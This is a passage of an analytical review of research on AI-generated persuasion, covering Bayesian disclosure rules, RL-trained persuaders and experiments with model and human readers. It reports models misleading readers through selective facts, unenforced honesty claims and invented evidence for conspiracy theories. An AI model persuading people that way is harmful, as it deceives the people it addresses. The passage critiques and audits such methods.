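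Li and colleagues reduced the computation by using a small model and keeping only the ten most-used styles. Results were much worse with fewer styles and changed little beyond 10 to 15. They didn't have to train the model, and a deployer could reuse the selected prompts as long as the payoffs and the mix of cases stayed the same.

The recommendation letter needs none of this, because ordinary code can make the random draw. The search is useful when nobody can list the states or predict how a reader will respond to different texts, but in those cases there is no known optimum to compare the result with.

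### What model readers leave untested

The same Llama model wrote the letters, made the hiring decisions, predicted those decisions for the obedience penalty, and classified each letter as a recommendation or not. If it misinterprets a phrase the same way in every role, the phrase will count as effective communication in the experiment. Using a different model as the employer would be a simple first check.

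The employer's prompt also supplies much of what the theory assumes about readers. It states the share of strong students and that professors may lie, and it instructs the model to judge the student by Bayes' rule before choosing the best response. Li and colleagues checked that the reader learned the best response in two easy cases, where they fixed the sender to be fully honest or to reveal nothing, but human employers get no such instructions.

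In the laboratory experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, people departed from the theory's predictions even under full commitment. A set of prompts that is close to optimal for a Bayesian reader could therefore do much worse with people, and Li and colleagues didn't test their prompts on human readers.

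## Stating the disclosure rule inside the message

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the employer's prompt listed the professor's writing styles but not how often weak students got a favourable letter. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, puts that number in the message. The writer tells the reader how likely the writer is to be honest or dishonest. The reader can then work out the disclosure rule during the conversation, which is why the paper says the method works "without pre-commitment".

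### A used-car dealer who admits to lying

Suppose 40 of every 100 cars of a certain age are sound. A buyer gains $2,000 from a sound car and loses $3,000 on a faulty one, so buying blind loses $1,000 on average. A dealer using the method would write a message with four parts:

1. The rule: "I always recommend a sound car. When a car has faults, I admit them 70 percent of the time, and otherwise I recommend it anyway."
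2. The description of the facts: "This car is sound."
3. The updated belief: "Out of 100 cars, I would recommend 40 sound ones and 18 faulty ones, so this one is sound with a probability of 69 percent."
4. The decision: "On average you gain $448 by buying, and nothing by walking away."

If h is the stated probability of honesty when the facts are bad, the reader infers this rule:

π(good report | good facts) = 1

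π(good report | bad facts) = 1 − h

With a prior μ₀ that the facts are good, the belief after a good report is

μ₀ ÷ [μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − h)],

or 0.4 ÷ 0.58 = 0.69 for the car. A dealer who keeps to this rule sells 58 cars in 100. The lowest honesty rate at which the buyer would still buy is about 56 percent, and it would bring sales to two-thirds, the ceiling for this prior and these payoffs.

### The set-up with model readers

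The researchers took everyday scenarios from an existing dataset of persuasion dialogues. In one, a horticulturist wants a neighbour to try vertical farming. A language model added a prior, payoffs and an honesty rate to each scenario.

The study compared two versions of the method. The semi-formal version shows the calculation, and the fully natural version puts the same reasoning into everyday language. The two baselines, called naive and strong, persuade without the Bayesian framework. In the "explicit" view, the prompts supply the numbers for the scenario, and in the "self-derived" view, the models must infer them.

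Each writer faced five model readers. Each reader took part once with an explanation of Bayesian persuasion in its prompt and once without. The table shows the average share of readers who accepted the proposal.

| Writer | Explicit: semi-formal | Explicit: fully natural | Explicit: naive | Self-derived: semi-formal | Self-derived: fully natural | Self-derived: naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
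| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
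| Gemma 3 1B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The strong baseline did about as well as the naive one, averaging 0.60 in the explicit view and 0.80 in the self-derived view.

Fine-tuning helped most where the writer had to do arithmetic. It raised the smallest Qwen model from 0.51 to 0.95 in the explicit, semi-formal condition. In the paper's example, an untrained model calculates a posterior of 0.545 instead of the correct 0.69 and leaves the reader's possible loss out of the expected payoff. After training, the 4B model gets both right. Fine-tuning added at most three points to either version in the self-derived view. The paper calls the benefits in that view "most pronounced" and reports that the tuned 0.6B model overtook the untrained 4B model, but its table lists them at 0.93 and 0.94, respectively.

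### Who vouches for the rule

The explicit view produced the largest gains, but it is a poor test of whether a stated rule can replace commitment, because the experimenter already includes the honesty rate in the scenario description in the reader's prompt. The reader therefore doesn't have to trust the writer's statement of the rate.

On this view, the baselines also had a handicap. According to the published prompts, the naive writer got only the scenario, while its reader had numbers showing that accepting without further information loses on average. The instructions also barred every writer from adding benefits of the proposal or drawbacks of the alternative, so the naive writer had little to argue with. When DeepSeek wrote naive messages for a GPT-5 reader that knew about Bayesian persuasion, the reader accepted 4 percent of the time, close to the correct rate of zero. With semi-formal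 messages, it accepted 99 percent of the time.

The self-derived view is closer to a real reader's situation. In that view, the semi-formal version averaged 0.82, barely above the baselines, but the fully natural version reached 0.92. A strong reader, GPT-5 with the Bayesian explanation, accepted 92 percent of DeepSeek's fully natural messages and 65 percent of its naive ones. These results are the best evidence that the method persuades models when they have only the writer's word.

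### Reasoning or the look of reasoning

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* attributes the gains to Bayesian reasoning rather than formatting. The researchers removed parts of DeepSeek's messages in the explicit view to see which parts mattered.

| Part removed | Semi-formal | Fully natural |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Payoffs | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Updated belief (semi-formal: payoffs as well) | 0.88 | 0.79 |
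| Stated rule | 0.95 | 0.78 |

Removing the stated rule, which is supposed to replace commitment, lowered average acceptance by only three to five points. The averages understate the effect on some readers because the smallest ones accept almost anything. For GPT-5 with the Bayesian explanation, removing the rule from the fully natural messages cut acceptance from 60 to 35 percent. Even this drop is hard to interpret, because the reader's own prompt still contained the rule.

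The paper also argues that readers reject messages that contradict the underlying numbers. In one published exchange about a green-technology investment, the writer gives two probabilities that add up to 102 percent instead of 100, and claims a 90 percent chance of success when its own figures imply 60. The reader does refuse, but mentions neither error. It accepts the stated 50 percent chance of a good investment, notes that the expected gain is zero and prefers the safe option. It also objects that the writer admitted wanting the investment to happen.

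### What the human judges preferred

Twenty-five volunteers with backgrounds in AI research compared pairs of dialogues from the self-derived view and chose the better one in each pair on persuasiveness, emotional resonance, credibility, logic and fluency. The two Bayesian versions received 398 of the 625 choices, which the paper calls a 63 percent preference margin.

The choice of pairs inflates that figure. The researchers compared the two Bayesian versions with each other but did not compare the two baselines, so a Bayesian version was certain to win all 125 choices in one of the five pairings. In the other four, the Bayesian versions won 273 of 500 choices, or 55 percent.

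| Quality | Bayesian versions' share against the baselines: people | The same share: model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 61% | 42% |
| Emotional resonance | 42% | 54% |
| Credibility | 60% | 47% |
| Logic | 69% | 50% |
| Fluency | 41% | 48% |

Each percentage is based on 100 choices, so a 60 to 40 lead is only just outside the range expected by chance. People found the Bayesian versions more logical, but the five model judges found the baselines more persuasive.

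Several volunteers said they hadn't checked the calculations closely, but that the numbers made the argument "look very reasonable". One compared it to a teacher working at a blackboard. The researchers conclude that a formal presentation can make a message more credible even to people who don't follow the mathematics. This conclusion is in tension with the claim that formatting doesn't explain the gains. The volunteers also only judged texts and had nothing to lose by accepting a proposal.

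### Nothing binds the writer to the stated rate

The dealer who states an honesty rate of 70 percent can still recommend all 100 cars. A buyer who believes the statement will buy every one, expecting to gain $448 per car but losing an average of $1,000.

The statement is cheap talk, because a dealer with a faulty car can send the same four-part message as a dealer with a sound one. The buyer should therefore stay away, like the home buyers whose sellers could write anything. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) gives the condition behind both cases, which is that every message in use must be worth the same to a sender who cares only about what the reader does.

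*Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) measures the value of commitment as the difference between the sender's best payoffs with and without it. The dealer's best payoff is two-thirds of a sale per car with commitment and zero without it, so the whole gain from persuasion depends on commitment, which the method leaves out.

An unbound dealer also has no reason to state the true rate, or even a modest one. Under real commitment, a higher honesty rate reduces sales because the dealer has to admit more faults. If the rate is only a claim, the dealer might as well claim 95 percent and raise the buyer's belief to 93 percent.

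Admitting to some dishonesty might still build trust by sounding candid, but it also reminds the reader of the writer's motives, as in the investment exchange. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how well language models detect attempts to influence them, cites evidence that people trust research less when they learn it was privately funded. It also cites work suggesting that listeners are poor at noticing when a speaker exploits their likely inferences. A message that spells out the reader's inference may benefit from that weakness.

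People in the laboratory didn't treat an announced rule as binding when they knew it wasn't. In Fréchette and colleagues' sessions with unrestricted messages and a rule that bound only 20 percent of the time, senders announced fairly informative rules, averaging 0.48 on the informativeness measure. After seeing the ball, they switched to messages that scored 0.00. Receivers largely ignored the announcements, but responded strongly to the same kind of announcement when it always bound the sender. Nobody gave the model readers a comparable warning. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for honesty in language models, uses cheap talk as its baseline because a model usually writes after seeing the facts and can't bind itself to a policy that outsiders have verified.

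### Acceptance above the ceiling

The model that wrote the payoffs had instructions to make accepting without information a losing choice. In every scenario that follows those instructions, the prior is therefore below the reader's threshold, and the maximum probability of acceptance is below 1. Three published examples include enough numbers to calculate this maximum.

| Proposal | Prior that it is good | Reader's gain or loss | Ceiling on acceptance | Share the stated rule would recommend | Reader's average from always accepting |
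|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical farming | 0.8 | +1 or −5 | 0.96 | 0.86 | −0.2 |
| Learning to program | 0.4 | +1 or −1.5 | 0.67 | 0.58 | −0.5 |
| Green-technology investment | 0.3 | +1 or −1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.4 |

An acceptance rate of 0.98 is above all three ceilings. If it were measured on good and bad cases in their true proportions, readers would lose on average, which would mean the messages had misled them. For vertical farming, even a reader whose few refusals all fell on bad cases would lose 0.1 per case.

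The published prompts suggest a different explanation. The semi-formal writer receives the scenario, the prior, the payoffs and the rule, but no actual state. It is told to get the reader to accept, so it argues for acceptance every time. The 0.98 is then the acceptance rate after a favourable message, which can be as high as 1 without violating the ceiling. But the writer isn't following its stated rule, which for vertical farming requires a warning in 14 percent of cases. The prompts never tell it to give one, and a reader who knew this would refuse.

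The experiments therefore measure whether models believe a stated rule, not whether the rule would persuade them if the writer followed it. A better test would draw a state for each case, show it to the writer and count acceptances across all cases. Researchers could also tell half of the readers that nobody enforces the stated rate.

### What would make the statement true

The strongest defence of the method is that it tells the reader the rule, which solves half of the commitment problem. A deployer could make the rule binding by using ordinary code to select which faulty cars to recommend, at the stated rate, before the model writes anything. The dealer's message would then be accurate, and an auditor could check the rate.

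A reputation built over repeated dealings could also make the statement credible. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about cheap talk in general. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* reports that the method also beats the baselines in longer dialogues, but a buyer doesn't learn how a dealer's earlier cars turned out by talking to the dealer for longer.

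A reader can also check individual claims. In *Verification Required* (2026), a model reader has a limited budget for verifying what another model tells it. A car buyer could similarly pay a mechanic for an inspection, but inspecting one car can't show whether the dealer admits faults 70 percent of the time, only whether that car is sound.

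## Training and testing a generator against simulated and human readers

Li and colleagues searched for better prompts without changing the language model. Cheng and You instead trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes texts that earn a high reward more likely. The reward was how far a simulated reader's stance moved towards the writer's claim.

### A change of stance as the reward

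The writer receives a claim, for example that seat-belt laws exist mainly to raise money from fines, and writes an argument for it. The reader is Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. It rates its support for the claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support) before and after reading the argument. If the rating rises from 4 to 5, the writer receives a reward of 1. Training updates the writer's weights but not the reader's.

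The printed reward formula subtracts the highest score the writer could get from any response, instead of the reader's first rating. That would make every reward zero or negative, so the reported gains must have been calculated with the first rating. The error doesn't affect training, because neither number depends on the text.

The claims come from four collections: Anthropic's dataset on controversial topics, debates from debate.org, the Perspectrum dataset of claims and evidence from debate websites, and posts from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView. The training set has about 2,700 claims. The test set has 475 according to the main text and 375 according to the appendix.

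| Writer | Average gain, one round | Average gain, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B before training | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B after training | 0.03 | 0.38 |

Most writers barely move the reader in one round. A gain of 0.23 is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a single step. Training nearly doubled the 3B model's gain over three rounds. This brought it close to the gain of a model more than 20 times its size, but it was still less than a third of DeepSeek-R1's. The paper's table has no error bars, so the one-round differences between the weaker writers may be noise.

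Cheng and You also tried readers that the writer hadn't met in training. These are the one-round gains:

| Reader | 3B writer before training | 3B writer after training | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.48 |

The improvement carries over to the two new readers, and the trained 3B model persuades them about as well as DeepSeek-R1 does. But the choice of reader matters far more than the choice of writer. An untrained writer moves Mistral by 1.21 points but doesn't move Llama at all. Mistral may simply agree with whatever it reads, which would be easy to test by giving it irrelevant text or an argument against the claim.

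### Would a Bayesian reader move this much?

If the state is whether the claim is true, Bayes plausibility requires a Bayesian reader's belief after reading to equal the belief before, when averaged over true and false claims in the proportions the reader expects. This applies to the final belief, however many rounds of messages led to it. If the rating rises in proportion to belief, the average gain should therefore be zero. Mistral's gain of 1.48, on a scale with a six-point range, would mean that its belief rose by about 25 percentage points on average.

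The rating scale could account for some of this. The average score can rise even if the average belief doesn't, just as the adviser's letters raise the hiring rate from zero to two-thirds without changing the employer's average belief. With evenly spaced steps, though, this effect can't add more than one point. Suppose the reader reports 1 for beliefs μ below 1/7, 2 for beliefs from 1/7 to 2/7, and so on. The smallest concave function above this step function is the line 1 + 7μ, capped at 7, which is never more than one point higher. This gap limits a Bayesian reader's average gain, which gets close to one point only if the reader's initial belief is just below the next step. The same limit holds for a reader who rounds 1 + 6μ to the nearest whole number. DeepSeek-R1's gain of 0.23 with Llama as the reader is within the limit, but its 1.27 over three rounds and the 1.48 with Mistral exceed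 it.

An uneven rating scale would allow a larger average gain. Suppose a reader gives a rating of 4 at a belief of 0.5 but 7 at a belief of 0.6. The writer could produce a belief of 0.6 five times in six and a belief of 0 otherwise, which would raise the average rating by two points, to 6. One reader in six would then end up completely opposed, so the spread of rating changes would help show whether this happened, but Cheng and You report only averages.

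The test claims may also be true more often than the reader expects. If three-quarters of them were true, a reader who started at 50 percent and learned the truth about every claim would see their belief rise by 25 points on average. That seems unlikely here, because the claims come from debate sites and many of them are value judgments with no fact to learn.

The published prompts suggest a simpler explanation, that the setup never draws a true state of the world. The writer's prompt tells the writer that it knows the true state, but contains only the claim and an instruction to argue for it, so the writer supports every claim, true or false. A reader who knew this would learn nothing from the writer's support and would respond only to evidence it could check. But the reader's prompt says that the writer "still uses the information objectively", which encourages the reader to trust the argument.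 The gains therefore probably measure how much a model defers to one-sided arguments, with Mistral deferring more than Llama.

The missing state also affects Cheng and You's proposal to use mutual information to track how much each message reveals about the state, because mutual information is zero if the state never varies. They instead measure how similar the messages are to one another, and find that larger models repeat themselves less as a conversation goes on. Repeating less may be good strategy, but it isn't evidence of selective disclosure.

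Keeping the reader fixed is a problem for training too. An adviser trained against an employer who follows every recommendation would learn to recommend everyone. To steer a writer towards the optimal rule, the experimenter would have to draw a state in each episode, show it to the writer, and keep telling the reader how often the writer currently sends each message in each state. The reward would also have to depend on the reader's action. If it were proportional to the belief of a Bayesian reader who knows the rule, every rule would earn the same average reward, so training would not favour any of them.

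### Auditing a finished generator

Even a generator that comes out of badly designed training may follow a good disclosure rule, and someone with access to the system can check:

1. Fix the whole process that produces the published text, including any choice among drafts.
2. List the states and their true frequencies, and generate many texts for each state.
3. Sort the texts into messages without looking at the states that produced them.
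4. Estimate the rule. The estimate of π(s | ω) is the share of the texts for state ω that carry message s.
5. Check obedience. For each message, compute what the reader gains by following it and by taking the best alternative, with a margin of error.
6. Show texts to readers, ask for their beliefs before and after, and compare the answers with the posteriors that the estimated rule implies.

The second step costs little for a language model, but the number of texts depends on how close the rule is to the buyer's breaking point. In the example with four kinds of home, the buyer stops visiting if the phrase "quiet street or recent renovation" appears for more than 58.3 percent of the worst homes. Suppose the true rate is q, and an auditor wants an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that it is below this limit. If the other three kinds of home always get the phrase, the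 number of texts the auditor needs for the worst homes is about

n = [1.645 √(0.583 × 0.417) + 0.842 √(q(1 − q))]² ÷ (0.583 − q)².

| True rate for the worst homes | Visits per home | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.820 | 45 |
| 50% | 0.850 | 220 |
| 55% | 0.865 | 1,360 |
| 58% | 0.874 | 135,000 |

Going from 50 to 58 percent adds 0.024 visits per home but takes about 600 times as many texts to verify. A seller who has to prove that the rule is safe would be better off stopping near 50 percent.

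If the generator sometimes leaves the phrase out of better listings, the auditor has to estimate the buyer's whole total, Σ p(ω) π(s | ω) g(ω), where p is the probability of each kind of home and g the buyer's gain. With N(ω) texts for each kind, the variance of the estimate is

Σ [p(ω) g(ω)]² π(s | ω) [1 − π(s | ω)] ÷ N(ω).

Suppose the phrase appears for half of the worst homes and 95 percent of the homes in each other group. If the auditor generates the same number of texts for each group, the worst homes contribute about nine-tenths of the variance, so the auditor should generate most of the texts for them.

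Sorting errors can do more damage than small samples. If the classifier misses the phrase in one of every ten texts that contain it, a true rate of 60 percent will be measured as 54 percent, and a rule that buyers should ignore will pass a large enough audit. People should therefore label some of the texts by hand, especially those where the generator has paraphrased the phrase.

The last step is the expensive one because it needs readers. Suppose the seller uses the phrase for half of the worst homes, so that they make up 18 percent of the homes listed with it. A reader who takes the phrase literally will put this probability at zero, and will correctly recognise the remaining listings as the worst kind. Averaged over all listings, that reader will put the probability that a home is of the worst kind at 15 percent, although the true share is 30. If individual changes in belief have a standard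 deviation of 25 points, about 200 readers would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an average change of five points, and about 1,200 would do the same for a change of two. Each reader should see one text, sampled at the rate at which the generator would produce it.

The auditor should also compare beliefs message by message, because errors can cancel in the average. A reader who moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior passes the test on averages, since this reader's beliefs and the correct posteriors both average to the prior. But after seeing the phrase, this reader would give a probability of 24 percent instead of 18.

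### Whether simulated readers behave like people

Simulated readers would make the last step much cheaper if they responded as people do. Cheng and You asked 45 people on Prolific to assess their simulated reader and collected 149 assessments of three-round transcripts. The annotators found the direction of the reader's change reasonable in 77 percent of cases in the first round and 85 percent in the third. They rated the size of the change about 5 out of 7 for reasonableness.

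The annotators judged changes in simulated readers, so their answers show only that those changes looked plausible. A person reading the same argument might not have changed their view as much. The instructions also allowed a reader to become more supportive, become more opposed or keep the same view, as long as the response fitted the message. The check covered only Llama, the least persuadable of the three readers. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) similarly has a language model judge how human-like a simulated target's transcripts are, but a transcript can sound human even if the target's beliefs change by the wrong amount.

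*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes a direct comparison using a game that tests withholding. A persuader wants a reader to choose one of three policy proposals, and knows nine facts about them, four of which the reader doesn't know. The reader picks a second proposal if the persuader reveals nothing, and the third if the persuader reveals everything. The reader picks the one the persuader wants only if the persuader reveals some of the facts, including two particular ones, and withholds the rest.

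In one experiment the reader was a program that always chose the best proposal given its assigned values and the facts it had. In another, people played the same role with the same values. The table shows how often persuaders succeeded when they couldn't see what the reader knew or wanted and had to ask.

| Persuader | Programmed reader | Human reader |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 6% | 51% |
| People | 29% | 34% |

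A designer who tested o3 only on the programmed reader would have concluded that it couldn't persuade anyone and ranked it below human persuaders. With human readers, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders. The samples were small, as each kind of persuader played just over 40 games with human readers. Moore and colleagues also dropped 182 of the 413 games because the human reader's first choice didn't fit the assigned values. That should have left the more careful readers, so the gap between results with human and programmed readers might have been wider without the exclusions.

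Against the program, o3 revealed too much. It averaged 5.3 disclosures per game, compared with 2.5 for human persuaders, and asked fewer questions than they did. This is a poor strategy with a reader who combines every fact correctly, but it did not visibly hurt o3's results with people. Moore and colleagues suggest that people, unlike the program, respond to rhetoric and volunteer information about themselves.

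AI Realtor's simulated buyers also predicted real choices poorly. Simulated readers therefore seem more useful for finding obvious faults in a text than for choosing between two good ones.

### Building human errors into the reader

Cheng has since tried to make simulated readers less rational in controlled ways. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, give the reader a formula from psychology or economics in its prompt. One of them, due to David Grether, adds two exponents to Bayes' rule. For two states it reads

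posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the message in one state divided by its probability in the other. Setting both exponents to 1 gives Bayes' rule. If β is below 1, the reader learns too little from each message, which economists call under-inference.

In the recommendation letter example, the adviser's best rule depends on the employer's β. The prior odds that a student is strong are 1 to 2, and the best rule for a Bayesian employer gives a good letter a likelihood ratio of 2, which leaves that employer exactly indifferent about hiring. With β = 0.5, the same letter raises the employer's belief to only 41 percent, so the employer hires no one. To persuade this employer, the adviser can recommend only a quarter of the weak students, which lowers the hiring rate from two-thirds to one-half. With β = 2, the adviser could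 recommend 71 percent of the weak students and reach a hiring rate of 80 percent, above the two-thirds maximum for a Bayesian employer.

These errors also shift the average belief. If the adviser keeps the original rule, the average belief falls from 33 to 28 percent with under-inference (β = 0.5) and rises to 44 percent with over-inference (β = 2). Over-inference could therefore produce gains like Mistral's, while under-inference hurts the writer in this example.

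Cheng and colleagues tested the formulas on trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The prosecution presented its evidence in three rounds, and the simulated court gave its belief and verdict after each. Large models mostly followed the formulas. After the first round of prosecution-friendly evidence, GPT-5 convicted in 87 percent of cases when told to use Bayes' rule and in 26 percent when told to move only part of the way from a reference belief. But GPT-OSS-120B, another large model, convicted slightly more often under the second instruction. The order of the evidence affected verdicts even when the prompt asked for Bayesian updating, although order should not matter to a Bayesian who has seen all the evidence.

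Small models needed training, so the researchers rewarded them for stating beliefs close to the formula's answer. This cut the average error by 26.5 percent across three models on parameter values outside the training range. The remaining error was between 17 and 23 percentage points, about twice the difference between a Bayesian employer and one with β = 0.5, so these readers are too imprecise to locate a threshold.

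Some evidence suggests that the formulas match real decisions. Cheng and colleagues fitted Grether's exponents to the verdicts in 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases, and put the exponents in the prompt. For the stronger models, this improved the match with the real verdicts by roughly 5 to 9 percent over a persona prompt. The comparison would be biased towards the formulas if the exponents were fitted to the same verdicts the models had to predict.

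Writers trained against a mixture of reader types changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than writers trained only against Bayesian readers, even when GPT-5-mini was the reader. Training on a mixture is a sensible precaution when nobody knows how the real readers update their beliefs. But GPT-5-mini is also a simulated reader, and the study didn't test the writers on people.

### When people respond to more facts

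The largest experiments with people seem to contradict the theory of withholding. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) found that language models persuaded people more when they packed a conversation with factual claims. The study, later published in *Science*, covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political positions.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position, talked with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation and compared the final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

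Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Across strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the strategies but not the number of claims, so this association may partly reflect other differences between the prompts.

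This conflicts with the theory less than it appears to. In the listing example, detail did harm because buyers knew the rule and noticed which homes lacked it. Hackenburg's participants had no such rule to reason from and couldn't see what the model would have said for the opposite position. When readers don't consider how the facts were selected and each fact counts separately, the best strategy is to mention every fact that helps, as in the easy case of Wojtowicz's problem. A model can do that while withholding every fact that favours the other side. The study counted the claims a model made but not the unfavourable facts it left out.

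Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. With the instruction to use facts, 62 percent of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other strategies. Training also lowered accuracy, but by less. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change a person's opinion, then had it pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This reward is close to Cheng and You's, but it is based on real people's reactions. It did not penalise false claims, and using it increased persuasion by 2.3 points for open models while lowering the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

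False claims may not have been what persuaded people. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information didn't make it more persuasive, though this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A generator that sticks to the truth might therefore be nearly as persuasive.

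### Restricting the writer to true statements

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested such a restriction. American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued for or against it. In one study the prompt allowed the model to lie, and in the next the prompt required accurate and truthful arguments.

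| Instruction | Change in belief, model arguing for | Change in belief, model arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying allowed | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The restriction reduced the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than 60 percent. Its ability to argue against them fell by an amount small enough to be due to chance. The two groups were recruited separately, so the comparison is less reliable than a single randomised trial, but the difference is large.

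Part of the drop came from the 15 percent of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest for the average to be +4.6. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to these failures, but by this arithmetic, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of it. The split is rough, because the model probably failed most often on the least plausible theories.

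A rise of 7.8 points from mostly accurate claims is consistent with verifiable disclosure to readers who are not sceptical enough. The model could still choose suggestive facts and leave out the context. Receivers in Farina and colleagues' laboratory game were too optimistic by a similar amount.

Newer models responded very differently when Costello and colleagues, in a further study, gave four of them permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, and between 41 and 89 percent of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model will write truthfully without being told to, or that it will follow a rule that requires misleading text.

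These experiments also show why an audit has to look at readers' beliefs after each message. When the prompt allowed lying, belief rose among people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory about as much as it fell among those who heard the case against. The average therefore hardly changed, as Bayes plausibility requires. But a coin toss had decided which side the model argued, so a reader who knew that would have learned nothing from the side it took. When the model was told to be accurate, people who heard the case for a theory ended with belief at roughly 60 out of 100, although a fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Most of what the model told them would have passed a claim-by-claim check.

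## Whether readers gain or lose

A reader who knows the disclosure rule and updates by Bayes' rule can't lose, on average, by reading the messages. Such a reader could always ignore the text and take the action that is best under the prior, so picking the best action after each message does at least as well:

Σ τₛ × (best expected payoff given s) ≥ best expected payoff under the prior, summing over all messages s

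Here τₛ is how often the sender sends message s. The inequality holds however little the sender cares about the reader, but it only compares the reader's expected payoff with what they would get if they heard nothing. When the reader would say no by default and the sender wants a yes in every state, the sender's optimal rule leaves the reader with no gain. The home buyer, for example, gets 0 instead of the 0.5 that full disclosure would bring.

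A reader with several things to decide can gain a little more. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a reader who guesses n yes-or-no facts and gains 1 for each correct guess, while the sender wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. Suppose a home could have ten features, each present in 30 percent of homes and independent of the others. A buyer who hears nothing guesses "no" for every feature and gets seven right on average. Under the seller's best rule, the buyer guesses "yes" for six features, twice as many as the average home has, and still gets only seven right.

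The seller and the buyer compete for a limited total. On average, the number of "yes" guesses (the seller's score) plus the number of correct guesses (the buyer's score) can't exceed the number of features plus the number the home has, which is 10 + 3 = 13 here. If the seller averages six, the buyer can average at most seven.

Correlated features can make the seller's task harder, because a message that raises the buyer's belief in one feature may lower it for another. But the seller can always show the home's record beside that of a randomly drawn home without saying which is which. The buyer then guesses "yes" for any feature that either home has. With these frequencies, that gives 5.1 "yes" guesses, so the buyer gets at most 7.9 correct, however the features are correlated. In general, Yachbes and Tardos prove that the reader gets at most half of the improvement full disclosure would bring.

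### Losing money on true statements

The guarantee fails for readers who don't ask why the writer chose the facts they see. Suppose a home has five attributes, each good in half of all homes and independent of the rest. Each good attribute is worth 1 to a buyer, and a visit costs 2.8. The listing has room for one fact, and the generator reports a good attribute whenever the home has one. A buyer who assumes the other four are average expects a value of 1 + 2 = 3 and visits.

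| Buyer | Share of homes visited | Average gain per home listed |
|---|---|---|
| Hears nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Reads one good fact and assumes the rest are average | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| Reads the same fact and knows how the generator chose it | 0 | 0 |
| Reads all five facts | 0.50 | +0.32 |

Every statement in these listings is true, yet the trusting buyer would do better not to read any of them. Real readers probably fall between the two extremes, like the receivers in Farina and colleagues' experiment, who discounted selected evidence but not enough.

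A reader can also lose by believing the wrong rule, like the buyer who trusts the car dealer's claimed honesty rate, or by reading a slogan that makes every home seem worth a visit.

### The case for designing text this way

Defenders of the approach can point out that someone comparing a hundred homes won't read everything about each one and needs a selection. In Guo and Spiess's test, a few well-chosen features informed a simulated reader better than the full record did. Selection by a seller can also help. A buyer who reads "quiet street or recent renovation" is better off than one who is told nothing, provided the seller uses the phrase only where it is true.

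The stronger argument is that a disclosure rule consists of numbers, so an auditor can check it and the designer can require a minimum gain for the reader by adding a constraint to the linear program. In the example with four kinds of home, guaranteeing the buyer a minimum gain would reduce the seller's payoff as follows.

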